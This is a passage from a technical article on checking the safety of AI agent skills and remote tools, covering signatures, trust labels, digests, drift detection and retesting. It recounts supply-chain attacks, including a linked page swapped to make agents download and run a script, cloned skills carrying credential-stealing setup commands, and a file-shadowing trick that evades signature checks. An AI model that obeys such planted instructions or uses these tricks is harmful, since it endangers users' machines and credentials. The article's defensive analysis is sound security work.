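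The fourth stage produces a skill card, which lists the skill's owner, licence, purpose, known risks and kind of output. The author writes the card and a reviewer checks it. NVIDIA's review questions include whether the description matches the executable files and whether the skill needs every permission it requests. The card makes the author's claims easier to check but does not show that they are true.

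Finally, NVIDIA signs the skill's folder and publishes the signature as a separate file, so users can check that their download is the version NVIDIA reviewed.

NVIDIA designed this pipeline for skills from its own product teams, so it knows who wrote each one and can ask for changes. A public registry that accepts packages from strangers could copy the separate reports, but it would have to trust the author's tasks and skill card much less.

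### What a signature proves

To sign a package, the signer computes a digest of its files and uses a private key to produce a signature for that digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed those exact bytes. A certificate links the key to a name such as NVIDIA's, but the signature shows that NVIDIA approved the files only if nobody has stolen the key.

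NVIDIA says that its signature covers every file in the skill's folder, including those the scanner skips. A valid signature therefore doesn't show that the scanner read every signed file.

The verification command that NVIDIA recommends includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which makes the verifier ignore any file that the signature doesn't cover. This may be convenient, since downloaded folders often contain extra files, but it also lets added code go undetected. Suppose a signed skill contains a Python script that imports pandas, and somebody adds a file called `pandas.py` to the script's folder after signing. The script would normally load the added file instead of the real library, and the check would still pass because the signed files are unchanged. A user can prevent this by leaving out the option or by deleting any file that isn't in the signed list.

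### Untrusted until verified

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a skill is untrusted code until someone verifies it, regardless of who signed it or which registry it came from. A signature ties the files to a signer, but it doesn't show that the skill behaves as its manifest claims. Software that runs an unverified skill should therefore ask a person for approval before every action it can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment.

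Asking every time soon stops working, because busy people approve everything. Metere's answer is to keep the requirement and add a separate verification process. Once that process has covered certain actions, the software can stop asking about those and no others. Each manifest carries one of four levels:

| Level | Basis | When the software asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None (the default) | Before every irreversible action |
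| Declared | An authorised signer examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside the declared list |
| Tested | The skill also passed a test with simulated hostile agents | As for declared, with an added check that can end the session |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof covers the skill's behaviour | As for tested |

The operator (the person or organisation running the agent) sets the level, or authorises someone else to set it, before the session starts. A registry's "verified" mark would therefore not make `csv-summary` verified unless the operator had chosen to rely on that registry.

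A skill reaches the tested level only if the changes that actually occurred to a set of files and other objects exactly match the changes that the log records as approved and carried out. Each change consists of an operation and its target. If the log records that the skill deleted `old.csv`, but `sales.csv` has disappeared too, the skill fails because the second deletion is missing from the log.

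The criterion does not test whether the content of a change was right. It also misses theft that changes no files, a gap that Metere acknowledges. For example, the tools in `csv-summary` only read, so D and S are both empty and match. Version 1.1.0 would pass, and the version that steals keys could also pass unless another control stopped the outgoing data.

The check made no errors in 27,000 simulated runs. The deliberate faults in those runs were the four kinds that the criterion catches by definition, so the result mainly shows that the software implements the definition correctly. A second experiment used harmful requests written by ten families of models. Neither experiment tested whether the process can separate good published skills from bad ones. Metere works for Enclawed, whose framework the proposal is based on.

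The default doesn't depend on those experiments. A signature doesn't establish how a package behaves, so other evidence is needed. At Metere's declared level, that evidence can be a careful review by a named person, with no test run. The proposal protects less well against tools like `csv-summary`, because a package that never takes an irreversible action never triggers an approval request.

### Curation and AgentNode's trust levels

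Curators can also edit the packages they select. Chainguard, a security company, checks popular skills from community registries against its own rules, which cover problems such as unrestricted access to the command line. Automated agents then fix the problems one at a time, and Chainguard publishes every change. It checks the skill again when the original or the rules change. The edited skill has a different digest from the original, so test results for the original don't apply to it.

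The AgentNode registry labels packages "verified", "trusted" or "curated", and its software development kit accepts any of these as the minimum level for a package. The documentation for versions 0.4.0 and 0.5.1 doesn't define the labels. Their order suggests that "curated" is the highest level, but it doesn't show whether anyone at AgentNode reads the code of curated packages or which tests verified packages have passed.

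In version 0.4.0, AgentNode's automatic mode ran trusted and curated packages inside the agent's own process, and ran verified and unverified ones in a separate process. A package marked "verified" therefore had no more freedom when it ran than an unverified one.

A package labeled trusted or curated, by contrast, gained access to the agent's memory, which may contain access keys and the user's conversation. Wrongly assigning either label could therefore have had worse consequences than wrongly assigning "verified".

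In automatic mode, AgentNode 0.5.1 runs tools in a separate process whatever the package's level. Developers can run a tool inside the agent's process only by setting `mode="direct"`, which the documentation describes as a trade-off for performance.

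## Recording the result and testing again after changes

The registry tested `csv-summary` 1.0.0 on 3 November 2026. A user who installs it in January relies on a two-month-old result, and an agent still using it in June relies on a seven-month-old one. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". During the gap, the author can publish a new version, pandas can release an update, or a website can change its contents, all without anyone having to notify the registry.

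### Four things that can change

The package changes when somebody publishes a new version, and that person may not be the developer. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes compromised packages on npm and PyPI that delivered a program for stealing developers' credentials. A passing result for an earlier, clean release doesn't show whether a later release has been compromised in this way.

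Dependencies can change while the package stays the same, as pandas can for `csv-summary`.

A package may also rely on a remote service or document. ClawHub's *Agent Trust Protocol*, a skill's page in a public registry, warns that the skill's installation guide points to GitHub repositories without naming a fixed version, so their contents could later differ from what the registry reviewed.

Finally, the description can change, whether it is in the package, the registry's listing, or the tool list that a remote server sends to each client.

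| What changes | Does the package's digest reveal it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Package version | Yes, if the installer compares digests | – |
| Dependencies | No | A lock file with a digest for every dependency |
| Remote service or document | No | Repeated calls to the service, or a saved copy of the document |
| Description | Only if the text is inside the package | A separate digest of the listing and the tool list |

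A fixed digest protects users only if their software rejects files that don't match it. It also keeps them on the tested version even after a security fix comes out, so somebody has to test the fix and approve a new digest.

### A skill whose linked page changed

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated an attack that no package digest could reveal. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR built a skill called `brand-landingpage` that supposedly made web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR left the setup instructions out of the skill and had the agent follow documentation at a link to a domain that AIR controlled.

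At first the link led to Google's documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. The maintainers of a popular skill marketplace accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script.

The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached. AIR puts the number at about 26,000. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time.

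The attack works whatever the true number is. It required no change to the skill's files, so their digest could stay the same from the scan to the attack. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill on GitHub and found the file still online in September, three months after AIR published its report. A registry could scan that file every day and get the same clean result. A sandbox test before the swap would probably have passed too, because the agent would have read the genuine documentation.

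To notice the swap, a registry would have to save the linked page during the test and compare it with the live page later. Even that can fail, since a server can show one page to the registry and another to users' agents.

### Cloned skills that became malicious

In an attack the following month, the skills' own files changed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a timeline for copies of the skills that come with Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies appeared on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry.

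| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates a lookalike organisation on GitHub and copies Paperclip's source code |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs, and the skill files are still unchanged copies |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the same repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a setup guide with malicious commands in seven places, and the skills reach the registry's trending list |
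| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories |

A test of the skill files on 5 July would have given an accurate result, but that result would have been worthless by 11 July. The malicious skills then stayed available for 22 days. By the end, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs, but this total doesn't measure the number of victims because the counters don't identify unique users and include installs from before 11 July.

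The skills gained installs while they were harmless and kept their install counts after the files changed, because the counts were tied to the listing rather than to a specific version of the files. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security products for agents, but archived pages support Zenity's account of when the skills were trending.

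A digest would have helped here. The new setup guide changed the contents of the skills' folders, so software that accepted only the tested digest would have rejected them. But the registry would have had to hash the right files. On 6 July the malicious code was elsewhere in the repository, so a digest of the skill folders alone would not have detected it.

### Recognising a tool by its responses

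A remote tool gives the registry no files to hash. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, identify a tool by its responses instead:

1. When a registry or user first accepts the tool, a program generates up to 512 valid calls from its input schema and stores the responses as a reference.
2. The program removes fields that are expected to vary, such as timestamps, and puts the remaining fields in a standard order.
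3. At each later check, it repeats a secret random selection of the calls. It gives each new response a distance from the stored one, between 0 (identical) and 1 (completely different).
4. It averages the distances and accepts the tool only if the average is no higher than a threshold.

When there is only one candidate to check, the threshold is:

threshold = s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here s is the distance between two sets of responses from the unchanged tool, which allows for its ordinary variation. The second term allows for chance in which m calls are selected. With δ = 0.05, this term is 0.48 for 8 calls, 0.24 for 32 and 0.06 for 512. For a single call it is 1.36, more than the largest possible distance, so the check would accept anything.

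Suppose the reference for `csv-summary` 1.0.0 contains averages for 512 files, and one file in ten has a blank cell in the column. Version 1.1.0 gives a different average for the files with blank cells. If each mismatch counts as 1, the average distance is about 0.1, which would normally pass with 32 calls but fail with all 512. If a tool is known to always give the same answer to the same input, a registry could apply a stricter rule and investigate every mismatch.

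Chen and colleagues used such a rule to follow 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers for eleven weeks. They made each call three times at the start and repeated the calls on eleven later occasions. Any later difference counted as drift if a tool's first responses had all matched; otherwise, only a difference larger than the initial variation counted. After 24 hours, counting every difference would have flagged 12 tools. Six of these were within their normal variation and two were measurement errors, which left four.

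By the end of the study, seven tools had drifted. Three belonged to a weather server, whose output should change with the weather. Another recommends AWS documentation pages. Its distance rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, although the server's recorded version never changed. The researchers attribute the drift to the documentation service behind the tool but don't know what changed there.

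The other three tools changed when the researchers had to reinstall four npm servers at their recorded versions. The tools' distances jumped to between 0.80 and 1.00 and stayed there. All the changed responses were error messages for invalid arguments. The servers rely on a development kit that accepts a range of versions of a validation library, and the reinstallation installed version 4.4.3. The researchers hadn't recorded all the installed dependencies at the start, so they don't know which version it replaced.

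A reworded error message is probably harmless, but the same kind of dependency change could just as easily alter an average or bring in a compromised library without changing the server's version number. A lock file covering every dependency would have prevented the change.

None of the seven changes is evidence of malice. The researchers chose servers that came from reputable publishers and needed no key, and they called only tools that read data, so 7 out of 59 isn't a rate for MCP tools in general.

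Comparing responses also misses many drifted tools. The researchers applied a threshold rule with at most 32 calls per tool to their final set of responses, and it flagged only three of the seven drifted tools. Three of the four it missed had one stored call each.

More test calls don't always help. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced tools with altered versions, and two of the altered tools passed every check. One of them calculates the determinant of a stored matrix, but the generated calls named matrices that didn't exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error. A tool that returns the right answer but also sends the user's data elsewhere would also pass.

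### How quickly registry listings change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measures changes in the official MCP registry using 120 snapshots over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. The descriptions studied are the registry's own summaries, of at most 100 characters. The study doesn't cover the tool descriptions that a server sends to a model, or what the tools do.

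Within 30 days, 3.3% of servers had changed their description, and within 89 days, 6.9% had. Within 30 days, 11.9% had changed at least one part of their entry, such as the description or version number. About three quarters of the servers never changed their entry during the study.

The daily rate gives a misleading picture. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If each change affected a random server, the share changed after 30 days would be:

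1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%

This is three times the measured share because some servers change repeatedly. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

Rechecking only the servers that change often would have missed most of the servers whose descriptions later changed in Bharti's test, which ranked servers on their past changes and selected the top 5%. The selection included only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% of all servers whose descriptions changed. Few servers had earlier description changes to rank them by, and about half of the changes came from servers that joined the registry after the ranking.

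Bharti recommends comparing each description's digest and rechecking the description as soon as the digest changes, which would mean about 39 rechecks a day. A regular sweep of the whole registry would cover the rest, checking about 2,700 servers a day if done weekly or about 630 if done monthly.

Bharti also runs a scanner that judges these descriptions, and checked its stored verdicts. Of 18,543 verdicts, 747 (4.0%) applied to text that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of the 747 had expired, so expiry dates alone would have left nearly all of them in force. In 379 cases the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because the scanner's copy of the registry lagged. These counts come from one scanner, but they are a good reason to bind every result to a digest and to download a fresh copy before testing.

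### A complete record for `csv-summary`

A useful record must include what the registry tested, what happened, and when the result stops being valid. Existing formats cover much of this. For example, in-toto, an open framework for signed records about software, has a test result format that includes the overall result, the configuration, and lists of tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. The format has no list for skipped tests, so a registry has to add one. OpenTelemetry's *Test* provides suitable terms, with "skipped", "aborted" and "timed out" as separate statuses from "failure".

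The record below covers version 1.0.0. It uses an invented layout and includes the refusal tests, which check that `describe` rejects paths outside `/data`.

```yaml
package: csv-summary 1.0.0
package_digest: sha256:<digest>
listing_digest: sha256:<digest>
tested: 2026-11-03
expires: 2027-02-01
test_files_digest: sha256:<digest>

dependencies:
  lock_file: locked.txt
  lock_file_digest: sha256:<digest>
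  contents: pandas 2.2.3 and five others, each with version and digest
  remote_services: none declared

environment:
  image: python-3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>
  system: Linux, x86-64, gVisor
  installer: pip 26.2
  user: unprivileged
  network: package mirror during download, then none

results:
  installation: passed, 7 wheels, nothing built from source
  import: passed, 2 of 2 entry points
  smoke: passed, 2 of 2 tools called
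  unit: passed, 2 of 2, including a column with a blank cell
  refusal: failed, 0 of 5 requests refused by the tool

skipped:
  - calls chosen by a model
  - web addresses as input, with a network connection
  - macOS, Windows and other versions of pandas

observed:
  connections: example.com, blocked, during a refusal test
  decoy_file: opened and its contents returned, during refusal tests
  decoy_variable: absent from all output
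  unexpected_writes: none
```

The package passes all four standard tests, so many registries would mark it as verified. The record also shows that `describe` returned the contents of a decoy credentials file and tried to open a web address, which failed only because the sandbox had no network.

The manifest allows the tools to read any file, so the developer never promised to keep them inside `/data`. All users need to know about this access, whether or not they accept it.

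`test_files_digest` identifies the tests without revealing them, so the registry can keep some of them private and still prove later which ones it used. The registry should sign the whole record, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

The expiry date is 90 days after the test, though no study establishes the right interval. It limits how long anyone should rely on the observations without checking again. By then, pandas may well have a new release, and somebody may have found a flaw in the old one. The observations themselves don't expire, because they describe exact bytes in a fixed environment.

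### What badges and totals hide

A badge reduces the record to one word, so it doesn't show which tests ran. It can also stay in place after the evidence behind it has changed. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

The skills.sh registry publishes more than a badge. Its audit page for *skill-authoring* (2026) gives the auditor, the date (11 May), a medium risk level and the reasons for it. One reason is that the skill tells the agent to fetch web pages that could influence its behaviour. A reader in December can see that the audit is almost seven months old and that new web content could make it out of date. These details give the reader grounds to question an old pass, though they wouldn't correct a mistaken one.

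A numerical score looks more informative than a badge, but adding up the stages can hide just as much. agentpk, a program for packaging whole agents, publishes its weights:

| Level | Points | Deduction if skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the package | 20 | – |
| Automated analysis of the code | 30 | – |
| Analysis by a language model | 25 | 15 |
| Run in a sandbox | 25 | 25 |

A score of 90 or more earns the label "Verified", and 75 to 89 earns "High". The documentation doesn't specify whether a package that skips the sandbox only misses that level's 25 points or has another 25 deducted as well. With full marks on the first three levels, the package would score 75 in the first case and be labeled "High", although nobody has run the code. In the second case, it would score 50 and be labeled "Low".

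On the more generous reading, a package that ran could presumably also score 75, if it lost 25 points because its code didn't match its manifest. The two packages would have the same total, even though the first needs a sandbox test and the second needs an explanation from its author.

agentpk does withhold "Verified" from any package that skips the sandbox, whichever reading is right. But a package can lose up to ten points and keep that label, and the label doesn't show what it lost them for. The score also measures how well the manifest matches the code. Version 1.1.0 of `csv-summary` could get 100 points and still return wrong averages.

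Adding up points also lets a strength in one area offset a danger in another, such as a well-formed manifest making up for an attempt to send credentials, which it shouldn't. A registry that wants a short label could use "4 of 4 stages passed, reads any file, tested 3 November" and link it to the full record.

### When to test again

A registry can detect many changes without running anything. Once a day, it can resolve the manifest's dependencies using prebuilt files only and compare the result with the lock file. It can also compare the digests of listings, tool lists and linked documents. Any difference triggers a retest.

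| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The package has a new digest | Run every stage. The new version starts as untested, and the old result stays with the old version |
| The manifest now selects other dependencies | Run every stage with a new lock file, and keep the old one |
| A description or schema changes | Compare it with what the tool does, then repeat the calls made by a model |
| A linked document changes | Have someone read the changes, then repeat the calls that rely on it |
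| A remote tool's responses drift beyond normal variation | Check the test environment, then repeat the smoke and unit tests |
| Users move to a new version of Python or npm | Repeat every stage in the new environment |
| Someone credibly reports an attack or a security flaw | Suspend the mark and run every stage at once |
| The record expires | Run every stage |

Expiry intervals should depend on how much can change without a new digest. Ninety days seems reasonable for a package that works offline, like `csv-summary`, and 30 days for one that uses an outside service. A remote server needs a check at least weekly, given how many servers in July's internet scan were missing after three days.

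Retests should also come at irregular times, because an attacker who knows the schedule can restore the harmless version for the day of the test.

### What a failed retest should trigger

To find out what changed, the registry first repeats the test in a fresh sandbox and, for a local package, also runs it with the old lock file. If `csv-summary` fails with the newest pandas but passes with 2.2.3, the new pandas or something installed with it is the likely cause. The old record remains valid for anyone who uses the old lock file. If the package now fails with the old lock file too, the cause is probably a remote service or the test environment.

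Chen and colleagues, for example, found that a file server's response had changed after 69 days because somebody had renamed a folder on the test machine. They excluded it from their results.

While the cause is unclear, the listing should change from "verified" to "under review", and agents that require the mark should stop installing the package automatically. The registry can then choose an outcome:

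- If the test was at fault, correct it, run it again and restore the mark.
- If the tool changed for a legitimate reason, store new reference responses and publish a new record.
- If the package is broken, withdraw the mark for the affected versions and tell the developer which test failed.
- If the package is malicious, block it by digest, suspend the publisher's other packages until someone has checked them, and warn everyone who may have installed it.

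Removing a malicious package's listing does not uninstall it from users' machines. Vercel and GitHub took down the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but as The Next Web notes, anyone who had already installed one has to remove it by hand. A registry should therefore publish a list of withdrawn digests, and the agent's software should check this list each time it starts a tool.

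Zenity Labs advises treating the machine as compromised if the malicious code ran, and replacing every credential the code could reach if nobody can rule out that it ran. To judge whether it might have run, users need the date of the first malicious version, so the registry should keep the old records and add the date and reason for the withdrawal.

Updating a description also shouldn't clear a failing result by itself. Bharti's scanner marks a verdict as stale when the description changes, but it still counts a failing verdict as a failure until a new check replaces it. Otherwise a publisher could clear a bad result by editing one word.

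### What users should still restrict

After a pass, users should still give a tool only the access it needs. For `csv-summary`, that means four settings:

- Install it from the registry's lock file with digest checks, and turn off automatic updates.
- Let it read only the folder that holds the user's CSV files. The operating system or a container has to enforce this, because the tool itself refused none of the test requests.
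- Block its network access, which it doesn't need for local files.
- Start it without cloud keys or other credentials in its environment variables.

These limits apply on the day of use, whatever has changed since the test.

A user can restrict a tool that needs the network to a list of permitted destinations. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale recommends adding this protection first, because a remote tool can start leaking data weeks after approval while its signature still matches. A proxy can enforce the list, and Kale says a lightweight one adds less than 10 milliseconds per call. But the proxy has to run where the tool's code runs, so if the tool runs on someone else's server, the user can only limit what the agent sends.

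A list of destinations wouldn't necessarily have stopped AIR's attack either. The skill openly named its documentation site, so a user would probably have permitted that site, and AIR could have put the script there too. For skills that fetch instructions, the agent's software should ask the user before running any newly downloaded code, even if the skill has passed every test.
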